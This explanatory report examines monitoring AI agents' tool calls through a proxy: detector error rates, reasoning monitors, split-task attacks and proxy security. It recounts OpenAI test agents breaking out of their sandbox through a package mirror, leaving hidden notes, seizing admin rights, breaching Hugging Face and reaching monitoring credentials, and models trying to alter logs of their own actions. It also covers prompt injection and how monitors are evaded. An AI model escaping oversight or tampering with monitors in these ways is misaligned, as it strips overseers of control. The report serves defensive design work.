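Snowflake, the vendor, tested its own detector on its own data, and it says the figures don't measure accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions for review, so the review can't show how many bad sessions the detector missed. Snowflake also doesn't give the total number of sessions, which an outsider would need to calculate the false-alarm rate. Its staff do a lot of security and engineering work, so an ordinary company might see fewer false alarms of this type.

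Most of the flagged sessions were legitimate work, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, that used the same methods as an attack. The detector raised these false alarms even though it had far more information than a proxy that receives only tool calls. The reviewers could clear the sessions because they also checked who had authorised the work.

Snowflake also cites an accuracy of 98.2 percent for fast decision models. Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when bad sessions are rare. In the example with 10,000 sessions, a monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.9 percent accurate.

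### What the user's request adds

Some of the missing context is easy to supply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether Claude Code, a programming agent, may carry out an action. Anthropic built it because users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and many had stopped reading them closely. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's own text, in case the agent persuades it to make a bad decision, or tool results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

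The developers also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The experiment is close to a direct test of what actions alone can show. A command that deletes files looks dangerous whether or not someone requested it, so a monitor that doesn't have access to the request either blocks legitimate work or lets some unrequested deletions through.

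The full system works in two stages. A fast filter gives each action a yes-or-no flag, and a slower check re-examines only the flagged actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second comes from 52 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 17 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

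In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a forced update that overwrites the shared history. Adding the user's words changes the problem from recognising a dangerous action to interpreting a vague instruction, and careful people disagree about such instructions too.

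With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per action, a session of 100 actions would have a 33 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal if the errors were independent. Claude Code limits the damage by telling the agent why an action was refused and letting it try a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks a person. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry, while a reviewer had to spend time on each of Snowflake's false alarms. An operator can tolerate many more false alarms when most only require a retry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the company has made the classifier standard on several plans.

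This classifier checks calls in Claude Code, but a proxy could run a similar check if the harness sent it the user's messages. Sapien's method of writing rules from the request could also work at a proxy. Either way, the deployer has to decide whose words count as an instruction. In the shop example, those are the manager's words, since the customer can't authorise her own refund.

Pramod and colleagues found further support for judging an agent's actions in the context of the conversation. Their benchmark has about 6,200 simulated sessions, including attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and attacks that plant instructions in a tool's reply. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, monitors told to judge the agent's action scored 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on the planted instructions, while monitors told to judge the content of the conversation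 scored 0.52 on the planted instructions. Even the simplest action monitors read the agent's whole message, which usually included some of its reasoning, so the scores don't show how well a proxy would do with tool calls alone.

The researchers also checked whether the first alert came at a useful time. In one session, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25, collects the passwords people send back, and emails them to the attacker at message 68. An alert at message 25 could prevent the theft, but one at message 71 would be too late. An alert at message 1, before the agent has done anything wrong, would interrupt the session for no visible reason. By this stricter standard, every monitor did poorly on the split tasks. Many alerts that count as successes in other benchmarks would therefore give an operator little chance to prevent the harm.

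### What the reasoning adds

Sometimes the call and the request are both in order, and the problem is why the agent acted. Suppose the shop's agent has found evidence that the parcel arrived, but issues the refund anyway because refunded tickets count as resolved. The customer asked for a refund, the amount is right, and the order exists. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could catch this if the agent writes down its motive, but a proxy that receives only the tool call would have no evidence of it.

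*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites a comparison by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI as evidence that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour more effectively than one that reads only its actions. When models exploited flaws in their training or followed planted instructions, they often wrote this in their reasoning.

The paper also explains why this might not last. A model may write out its reasoning because the task is too hard to do otherwise, or only because it tends to do so. Training could weaken that tendency, for example by penalising long reasoning. Models would still need to write out their reasoning for difficult tasks, so monitoring might keep working there. But deciding whether to issue a $48 refund isn't difficult, and a model could probably do it without writing down why.

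Experiments on written answers give some idea of how much a monitor misses when it can't read a model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints. In 55.4 percent of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its answer didn't mention it. The paper classes a further 11.8 percent of cases as unacknowledged and suggests that detecting these would require a monitor that examines the model's internal computations. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times, and also found that monitors did much worse without the reasoning. In both studies, those monitors saw only the model's final answer. A tool call has arguments and effects that a monitor can check against other records, so these figures may overstate what a proxy would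 miss.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, the provider will lose part of its advantage over a proxy, since both will have to rely more on the agent's actions.

Anthropic regards monitoring a model's actions and monitoring its reasoning as complementary because they fail in different cases. Checking the calls can catch a model that breaks a rule while hiding its intention, and reading the reasoning can reveal the intention behind calls that look harmless. A deployer that can use both methods has little reason to choose only one.

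### When several models share a task

Actions can also reveal a problem that no single model's reasoning does. Suppose a criminal plants instructions in a ticket at the shop whose support and accounting agents run on different providers' models. The support agent changes the card on a customer's account, and a few minutes later the accounting agent pays a refund to the card on file. Each provider sees only a routine action by its own agent. A proxy that handles both calls can refuse any refund to a card that changed in the last day. Any violation of this rule happens at a definite step, so a monitor of the kind Schneider described can enforce it exactly.

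Dividing a task can defeat safeguards that work on each part. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe on their own. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured the effect of dividing a task among separate sessions. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks, one of which was to build a kit for stealing passwords, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the required components. Across 1,080 runs, 18.7 percent of attempts succeeded when all the parts were in one prompt, 26 percent when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4 percent when each part went to a fresh session. A few models were no more vulnerable to divided tasks than to whole ones.

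Their detector, also called Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts write a list of components that harmful tasks require, and the detector records each session i as a row v_i of zeros and ones showing which components it produced. It combines the user's m sessions with a logical "or":

I = v_1 ∨ v_2 ∨ … ∨ v_m

If a is the row of components that one type of attack requires, the detector flags the user when

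|I ∧ a| / |a| ≥ θ

where the bars count the ones and θ is a threshold the operator chooses. A user who has produced three of an attack's four components scores 0.75. Harmless sessions in between don't lower the score, which is an advantage over a detector that averages or summarises a user's history.

This experiment kept each task within one family of models and linked the sessions by user ID. An attacker who used several providers or accounts would escape such a detector. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a user's past requests for a shared goal, and acknowledges that this search would also have gaps if the user's identity were split among providers.

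A proxy might close some of those gaps, but nobody appears to have published a test of one on a task split among models from several providers. The argument for it is plausible but so far rests on reasoning like the example of the changed card. Both agents' calls would have to pass through the same proxy, or through proxies that share their records. The proxy would also have to group calls by something the agents have in common, such as the customer's account, because MCP requests no longer carry even a session identifier.

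A monitor at the proxy would also need to do more than store the full history. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious steps caught it. A checklist like Magnet's would keep such a record, but a busy shop would probably tick many of the boxes through ordinary work, and the entries never reset.

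The proxy would still miss some divided tasks. If a person asks one model for the text of a fraudulent email and another for the code of a fake login page, both models reply with text and call no tools. The proxy would receive nothing until an agent tried to publish the page or send the email.

### Which violations show in the call

The refund agent and the scheduling assistant provide an example of each kind of violation.

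| Violation | What the monitor needs | Whether a proxy can have it |
|---|---|---|
| A refund of $480 when the limit is $100 | The call | Yes |
| Ten refunds of $100 to one card | Earlier calls | Yes, if it keeps a total for each card |
| A refund to a card that another agent has just changed | Both agents' calls | Yes, if both agents use it |
| A refund that the shop's instructions don't allow for this complaint | The ticket and the instructions | Only if it receives both and can interpret them |
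| A refund for a parcel that the agent knows has arrived | The evidence the agent found, or its reasoning | Only if the evidence passes through it, or the model writes its reasoning down and the harness sends it |
| An offered meeting time that depends on a private reason | Several runs with different reasons | Not from a single run |

For the first three, the shop can write exact rules and let the proxy automatically refuse calls that break them. The rarity of bad sessions matters much less here, because a $480 refund breaks the limit however rarely it happens. The next two require judging an instruction or a motive, so false alarms are a problem again, and the proxy should usually hold a doubtful refund for a person to review rather than refuse it. For the last, the shop should remove the private reasons before the agent reads them, and test the agent with different calendars before deploying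 it.

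## Whether the proxy itself can be trusted

A proxy can enforce the shop's refund limit only if nobody has tampered with it. It holds the payment company's credential, reads the customer's details and decides whether each refund goes through. An intruder who took it over would gain all three powers and could probably edit its log as well. Critics object that a proxy adds a new target at the point where a break-in would do the most damage. Two incidents in 2026 support the objection, although neither involved a proxy that judged an agent's actions.

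### The package mirror that became a way out

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they left their test environment through a program that OpenAI had installed partly to limit what they could reach. Agents that write software need to install packages, but OpenAI didn't want its test machines to contact public package libraries directly. It therefore ran a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages and passes them on. The mirror used Artifactory, a JFrog product. JFrog confirms that OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in copies of Artifactory that customers host themselves.

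The agents had been misusing the mirror since the spring. In May, some of them began leaving notes for one another on it, and on May 26 agents used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time. But according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were in early July. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the mirror, starting from a credential that many test machines shared. The main signals came after that:

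| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and the mirror, and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 4–5 | The mirror failed after days of heavy use by agents, and investigators found an administrator account that nobody had authorised | OpenAI took the mirror offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on July 7 |
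| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | None, because OpenAI hadn't noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected to the mirror | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

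In its July 5 repair, OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the flaws it knew about and restricted the requests that agents could make. The agents found another flaw and reached the internet again on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly, so the agent attacked the mirror, which it could still reach, and got out that way. A deployer who makes a proxy the only way out should expect a capable agent to attack the proxy.

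The agents could also use the mirror to deceive other machines. They got it to store their own file under the name of a trusted one, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine ran the file. Similarly, an intruder in the shop's payment proxy could tell the agent that a refund had failed when it had gone through, or change the refund's recipient after the policy check.

The incident is weaker evidence about a shop's proxy than it may seem. It happened in a test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had disabled safeguards, and one of the two models was a research prototype trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had built the mirror to supply packages, and nothing in it was meant to judge actions or recognise an attack. The mirror also ran a large general-purpose product with many features, which gave the agents more to attack than a proxy with a page of fixed rules would. Still,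 the incident shows that an intermediary isn't safe just because its owner installed it for security.

### Controls that fail separately

OpenAI's main security lesson is that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. Suppose the shop has two controls, A and B. The chance that both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

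If controls A and B each fail 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if an intruder who defeats A finds the password to B there, the chance that B also fails is close to 1. Both then fail about once in 100 times, and the second control gives the shop almost no extra protection.

OpenAI's own systems had connections of this kind. On July 19, agents read 956 entries from the cloud service where OpenAI kept passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. That tool had raised its alert less than three hours earlier. If the agents had obtained those credentials before the alert, they might have been able to interfere with it.

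OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the research environment and announced a number of changes. The network changes include:

- limiting outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations, with no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work except through a cached service
- two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines
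- controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits or opening new routes out
- isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

OpenAI is adding sensors to host machines, setting a common minimum level of monitoring across its research systems, and placing tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alert when someone touches them. Automated programs will regularly test whether the controls still work. OpenAI is also building a tool that can stop every test of a given type at once.

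These measures address the July failures, but OpenAI's report says they are still in progress and gives no results from testing them. The regular tests may be the most useful part for other deployers because, as OpenAI points out, gaps often open when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. A proxy that blocked every other route in January may not do so in March.

### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

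In the second case, human attackers targeted the supply of the proxy software. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. It usually sits between the harness and the model providers, not between the agent and its tools, though its maker also sells an MCP gateway. Developers install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times in a typical week.

On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the PyPI software library. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched each machine for environment variables (settings where developers often keep passwords), login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. The code sent what it found to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

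The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used by the system that built LiteLLM's releases, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The build system didn't fix which version of Trivy to use, and someone had compromised the scanner. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, which also contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the compromised scanner could read them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, described this as their understanding while investigators were still at work.

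The published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives "about 40 minutes". PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time into stages. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a period longer than either estimate, to check their machines.

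PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, counted about 47,000 in 46 minutes. Neither number is a count of victims, partly because some downloads come from sites that automatically copy everything on PyPI. LiteLLM and PyPI don't say how many people or organisations lost credentials. Some of those affected may never have chosen LiteLLM, because other packages install it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it, and 88 percent of them would have accepted the malicious versions.

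The attackers compromised the software package. LiteLLM and PyPI do not report any interception of traffic through gateways that were already running. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service were unaffected, and so were users of its official ready-made image, because that image specifies the exact version of each component. But the attackers had put part of their code in the gateway's own program, so anyone who installed a new gateway from PyPI that morning ran that code where companies keep the keys to all their models.

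Deployed gateways have had security flaws. In March, Dholakia and Jaff of LiteLLM reported that, based on their investigation so far, nobody could attack the company's proxy without logging in. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites an April advisory on a flaw in how the proxy checks callers' keys, and LiteLLM later fixed a different flaw, which let a request bypass the login check. The company was probably sincere in March, but a deployer shouldn't treat one clean review as proof that a proxy is secure.

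The evidence for two precautions is fairly good. Pinning exact versions protected users of the official image. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes a computer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Telnyx, a second package PyPI describes, was exposed for 3 hours and 42 minutes in a related attack, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked both attacks. However, a cooldown also delays urgent fixes. A company that waited three days to fix a login flaw in its proxy would leave the proxy open in the meantime, so it needs a way to exempt security updates.

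### Credentials in one place

A proxy that holds the credentials keeps them away from the agents, but a single theft can then expose every credential. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the credentials were stored before. In a simple example, 20 agents run on 20 machines and there are 20 outside services, each with one credential whose theft would cause a loss of V. Each machine, including the proxy, has a 1 percent chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others.

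- If each agent holds one credential of its own, the expected loss is 20 × 1% × V = 0.2V a year.
- If the proxy holds all 20, the expected loss is 1% × 20V = 0.2V, which is the same. The shop has exchanged small, fairly frequent losses for a rare large one.
- If every agent holds a copy of all 20, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent, and any break-in loses everything. The expected loss is about 3.6V.

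So the proxy is much safer for a company that has copied the same credentials everywhere, but on average it doesn't help one that already gives each agent only the credentials it needs. The comparison also assumes that thieves try equally hard everywhere, but they would try harder to break into the proxy. The shop would need to protect the proxy better than an ordinary machine just to keep the second figure at 0.2V.

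Short-lived credentials are the usual defense against credential theft. If the proxy's access to the payment company expires after ten minutes, a thief has at most ten minutes to use a stolen credential. PyPI recommends short-lived tokens for publishing software, and both LiteLLM and Telnyx have adopted its system for issuing them. That system would have removed the long-lived passwords that the compromised scanner found. It might not have been enough on its own, because code running in the publishing step could still request a new token. LiteLLM is therefore also separating its tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments.

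On July 13, during the Hugging Face incident, agents stole the key that the mirror used to sign its login tokens. On July 19, agents running on a different model found a copy of that key in storage that anyone on the network could read, and used it to make themselves new administrator tokens. Expiry dates don't help against someone who can issue tokens, so the signing key must be kept where an intruder in the proxy can't copy it.

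Separate administrators would limit what any one stolen account can do. The shop could let its fraud team change refund limits but not access credentials, and let its security staff manage credentials but not alter the log. To issue a forbidden refund and hide it, an intruder would then need accounts in both teams and control of the log. In the LiteLLM case, scanning and publishing were not separated this way, and the mirror's administrator rights let agents create accounts and run their own commands.

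OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried during training and tests to erase or alter records of their own actions, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. This suggests that a log can survive an agent's attempts to tamper with it if the agent has no access to where it is stored. The finding doesn't directly test the use of separate administrators, since the models weren't members of staff.

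### Decrypted traffic and stored prompts

A proxy reduces privacy even if nobody attacks it, and the more information it receives, the more it can leak. The shop's payment proxy reads names, orders and card details. It would judge refunds better if the harness also sent it the customer's complaint and the instructions to the agent, but then it would hold those as well.

Interception also has a poor security record. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) examined antivirus programs and company network devices that decrypted web traffic to inspect it. The researchers found that a website could detect such a product because the connection it received didn't behave like one from the browser named in the request. *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, a summary by Bursztein, one of the researchers, reports that such products intercepted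 4 to 10 percent of encrypted web traffic and most often weakened the encryption.

A browser normally checks a website's certificate and refuses outdated encryption. An interception product splits the connection in two, so the browser can check only its connection to the product, according to *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. If the product accepts a false certificate or weak encryption on its connection to the website, the user gets no warning.

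These findings are almost ten years old and concern browsers, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents today. But the shop's agent is in the same position as those browsers, because it can't check the proxy's connection to the payment company. This is true whether the proxy is an MCP gateway, which the harness contacts at the gateway's own address, or an egress proxy that substitutes its own certificate for the payment company's. A deployer can test whether the proxy checks certificates by pointing it at a server with an invalid one and confirming that it refuses to connect.

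The proxy can redact its logs to reduce what a thief could read later, as Racioppi's does when it replaces a card number with a commitment. The commitment includes a secret random value, without which a thief could recover the number by guessing. A payment card number typically has 16 digits, but the first six identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves nine unknown. If the log held a plain hash of the number, a thief who knew the issuer could quickly hash all one billion possibilities on a modern computer and see which one matched.

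Redaction may remove text that an investigator needs, and it leaves the order of the calls visible. *IntentMiner* (2025) describes an attack in which an intermediary follows the rules of MCP but works out what a user wants from the tool calls alone. If a personal assistant searches for cancer clinics, checks a calendar and then books an appointment, the names of the tools and services could reveal the reason even if every argument is redacted.

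### A relay its operator cannot read

Redacting logs protects against someone who steals them, but not against a dishonest proxy operator who reads the traffic as it passes. Some routers, which are services that forward requests from many customers to model providers, have abused this access. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study in which Liu and colleagues examined 428 routers. Nine inserted malicious tool calls into the model's replies, and 18 misused credentials that passed through. These routers sit between the harness and the model, but a rented proxy between the harness and the tools has the same opportunity, since it also reads all the traffic and can rewrite it. A company choosing an established vendor would probably face lower odds than 9 in 428.

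Testing a router before using it may not help, because two of the 428 routers changed their behaviour to avoid detection. If a router attacks one request in 10,000, a customer who sends 100 test requests has about a 1 percent chance of catching it. A router that waits for a particular tool name may never attack a test request.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, try to remove the operator's ability to cheat. Their router, which shares the name AEGIS with the gateway by Yuan and colleagues but is a different system, uses an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even its administrator can't read or change. A request passes through it as follows:

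1. A small program on the agent's side asks the enclave to prove what software it is running. The hardware answers with a signed hash of that software.
2. The program compares the hash with that of a version people have audited. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
3. If they match, it sends the request encrypted, so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The operator's ordinary software chooses an account with the model provider and supplies the credential, without seeing the request.
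5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged and returns the reply unchanged.

The researchers tried four kinds of attack by a dishonest operator, such as altering a command in a reply or searching the traffic for passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router but failed on theirs, which handles traffic with only 851 lines of code. To test whether others could check that code, they planted ten faults in a copy. One AI programming tool found eight of them and another found all ten. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, and Xie and colleagues don't present this as proof that an audit would be complete.

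The operator can still observe the size and timing of each encrypted message, and earlier research has reconstructed parts of a model's reply from these alone. The design also assumes that the enclave's hardware is secure, but researchers have broken into enclaves before.

This router is small and easy to check because it never examines or changes messages, but a monitoring proxy must at least examine them. The shop could put a few fixed rules inside the enclave, such as the $100 limit, and still have code that people can read in a day. A language model that judges each refund would be far harder to verify, because the enclave could prove which model was running but not that its judgements were good.

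### Delay

The added delay is one of the smaller drawbacks, provided the rules are simple. For a short request, Xie and colleagues' router adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds, while the model takes about a second to reply. The same software without the enclave adds 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for 2 milliseconds of the delay. The router's added delay rises to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one, which could matter to an agent that sends many screenshots.

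Delay becomes a real objection when a language model judges each call, as in Son's system. A shop can keep most calls fast by checking every call against fixed rules and sending only unusual refunds to a model or a person.

### When the proxy breaks down

If every refund goes through the proxy, a proxy outage stops all refunds. If the proxy and the payment company are each available 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, refunds work 99.8 percent of the time. The proxy adds about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A second copy of the proxy would remove nearly all of that, unless both copies depend on the same policy service and it fails.

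The shop has to decide in advance what happens in those 43 minutes. Failing closed makes some customers wait, while failing open lets refunds through unchecked. Let p be the chance that a given refund is wrongful, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of delaying a legitimate one. Failing closed is cheaper on average when

p > c / (L + c)

If a refund is $48 and delaying it costs the shop 10 cents in goodwill, failing open looks cheaper when fewer than one refund in 480, or about 0.2 percent, is wrongful.

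That calculation is too favorable to failing open, because p may rise during an outage. Someone who knows that the proxy fails open has a reason to break it, and can send the wrongful refunds while it is down. Agents may also break it unintentionally. OpenAI's mirror went down on July 4 because agents were using it so heavily. If it had been a monitor that failed open, that heavy use would have left the agents unmonitored.

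Failing closed therefore seems the better default for anything that moves money, deletes data or sends information out. The case is less clear for urgent work, such as rerouting ambulances, where a refusal could do more harm than most mistakes. Leaving reads unchecked isn't always safe either, since a look-up in the customer database can put protected details into the agent's context. A deployer could decide whether each tool fails open or closed by comparing the harm from a wrongful call with the harm from a delay. It could also queue refunds until the proxy recovers instead of refusing them.

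Limited evidence suggests that failing closed works as intended. When Xie and colleagues replaced their enclave's certificate, the program on the agent's side refused the connection before any request got through. A connection that breaks halfway through a reply is harder to handle. Their router doesn't retry once part of the reply has reached the agent, because the provider might then process the request twice. The shop's proxy would face the same problem if the payment company stopped responding after receiving a refund request. If the proxy only refused further calls, the shop wouldn't know whether the customer had her $48, but sending the refund again might pay her twice, so the proxy should check the refund's status before retrying.

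People can fail open too, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27. OpenAI is now working on a system that ends a test automatically if the people it alerts don't respond within a short time. That would protect against a missed alert, but not against a person who reads the alert and decides it can wait.

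## Combining the monitors and assigning responsibility

Nobody in the refund example has a complete record. The model's output shows what the agent intended, the shop's machine can log what its script did, the proxy has the exact request, and only the payment company knows whether the money moved. A fourth view is that monitoring in any one place is not enough, so the parties should link their records.

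*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues this for AI systems in general. Companies that run models, companies that build applications and people who report incidents each hold different information, and the paper calls for governments to help connect it so that investigators can trace a harm to its cause. It also notes that incident reports in healthcare work best when they lead to standard corrective actions. The shop likewise needs a way to match its records and someone to act when they conflict.

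### One identifier for one task

A trace identifier is a long random number that the harness creates at the start of a task and attaches to each request. Every program that handles a request copies the number into its own log. MCP no longer has a session identifier, but a final MCP proposal from Model Context Protocol fixes where a trace identifier goes. The shop's refund request might include this:

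```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90d3b84f62a1c0e97b5d2f4836-b2f09c4e71d8a635-01"
}
```

The longest string identifies the task and stays the same while the agent reads the ticket, issues the refund and sends the email. The next string identifies the operation that sent this request, so an investigator can work out which step led to which.

Agents don't have to send the identifier, and outside services don't have to log it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the protocol's Ruby software kit passes the identifier through unchanged and leaves the operator to connect it to a tracing system. If the payment company ignores the identifier, the shop can still match records by the refund number, 5520, which appears in the proxy's log. OpenAI also gives each model response an ID, and if the harness logs that ID beside the trace identifier, the shop can connect the model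 provider's records to the rest.

A trace identifier doesn't prove who sent a request, because a compromised harness could copy the number from another task. Each party also needs an agent identity that the agent can't write for itself. In the Kubernetes design by Podala Narasimha, the system that runs each agent issues it a unique identity. When an agent acts for a person, the gateway exchanges that person's login token for a narrower one that names both the person and the agent. Tool servers then allow only actions that both are entitled to take.

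### Three records of one refund

Suppose the customer paid $48 for an item with a list price of $84, and the shop joins these records:

| Source | Entry |
|---|---|
| The provider's copy of the model's output | Refund $48, followed by a message telling the customer that $48 is on its way |
| The proxy's log | Allowed and forwarded a refund of $84 |
| The payment company's record | Paid $84 |

No single record would raise an alarm. The model's output had the right amount, the proxy allowed a refund under $100, and the payment company paid the amount in the request. Together, the records show that the amount changed after the model produced it and before the proxy received it. The harness's trace would narrow down where. If the harness received $48, the most likely cause is a fault in its refund tool, perhaps one that fills in the list price. If it received $84, something between the provider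 and the harness changed the reply, as malicious routers have done.

Other disagreements point to different places:

| Model's output | Proxy's log | Payment company | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | Nothing | $48 | A route around the proxy |
| $48 | $48 | $84 | The proxy's outgoing connection, or the payment company |
| Nothing | $48 | $48 | A repeated request by the harness, or someone using the agent's identity |
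| "Refund issued" | Refused | Nothing | The model's message to the customer |

If the customer lied about her parcel, all the records will agree and the refund will still be wrong.

Some developers want stronger evidence than matching logs. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) describes a project in which the server signs its response together with the agent's signed request, so both sides have proof of what they exchanged. Another project stores separate hashes of the arguments a validator approved and the arguments the tool used, so a reviewer can detect any difference. WorkOS sells login software for MCP, and these are the developers' own descriptions.

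### The Kubernetes design in use

Podala Narasimha's reference architecture, published in October 2026, shows how a joined record could work inside one organisation. In his example, an automatic alert reports errors in an online checkout.

1. A planning agent receives the alert. It never reads the raw logs, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.
2. A second agent, which has read-only tools, fetches the logs through the gateway and gives the planner a structured summary.
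3. The planner proposes to restart the checkout service. The gateway's policy holds restarts of live services for approval.
4. An engineer reviews the exact arguments and approves the call. The approval applies only to that tool with those arguments, and it expires, so the agent can't use it for something else.
5. A tool server makes the change, and the server that controls the cluster checks the request again under its own rules.
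6. A single trace connects the alert, the approval, the tool calls and the control server's log.

The gateway repeats some of the control server's checks, such as the one that blocks reducing a service to zero running copies, because the gateway has more information about the task and can reject a call sooner. A burst of rejected calls also raises an alert, since it may mean someone is attacking the agent.

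Podala Narasimha considers these enforcement points independent. But if the same team writes both sets of rules, they may have the same gap. Both rules forbid reducing a service to zero copies, so neither would block an agent that asked to reduce a busy service from ten copies to one. Only the engineer asked to approve the call could stop it. He proposes to test independence by switching off the upper layers and checking whether the lower one still prevents the harm, but he hasn't run this test.

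His trace includes calls to the model but not what the model provider's own monitor finds. The provider has to send that separately.

### When the provider raises an alert

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains how such an alert reaches a deployer. OpenAI's system reviews the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions. If it flagged the refund agent, the shop would handle the alert like this:

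1. OpenAI sends a message to an address the shop has registered. The message contains only an alert number.
2. The shop uses that number to retrieve the alert, which gives a broad category, such as a possibly unintended data transfer, along with the request and response IDs. With zero data retention, the description of the reason is blank.
3. The shop finds the response ID in the harness's trace, then uses the trace identifier to find the proxy's record and the refund.
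4. Someone compares what the agent did with what the shop wanted.

The review happens after the model responds, so the refund may already have gone through. OpenAI can also block the rest of the conversation, but only if the harness uses features that let OpenAI recognise which requests belong together. Without those features, the shop can receive alerts, but OpenAI doesn't stop the agent automatically. Requests through the Chat Completions interface aren't covered at all. An alert marked as paused means that OpenAI registered a block, but the agent may not have stopped.

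Once the shop matched one of these alerts to a task, the proxy could hold every later call with the task's trace identifier, even if the harness had switched to another company's model. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending actions for an affected conversation, and a proxy could enforce this if the harness didn't.

Snowflake has built part of this connection into its Cortex AI Gateway, which checks MCP tool calls before they run and keeps the log in the customer's Snowflake account. Snowflake was a design partner for Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for detecting misuse without keeping customers' data, and it built the gateway's detector to receive OpenAI's safety signals. Snowflake expects the signals to help security teams decide which sessions to examine first, but it gives no figures for this benefit and doesn't describe the gateway stopping an agent in response to a signal.

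### Whether the layers add up

Suppose one monitor catches 80 percent of failures and another catches 70 percent. Their combined result depends on how many of the first monitor's misses the second one catches. If that share is c, then

caught by at least one = 0.80 + 0.20c

If the misses are independent, c is 0.7 and the two monitors catch 94 percent together. If the second monitor catches only failures that the first already catches, c is zero and the total stays at 80 percent.

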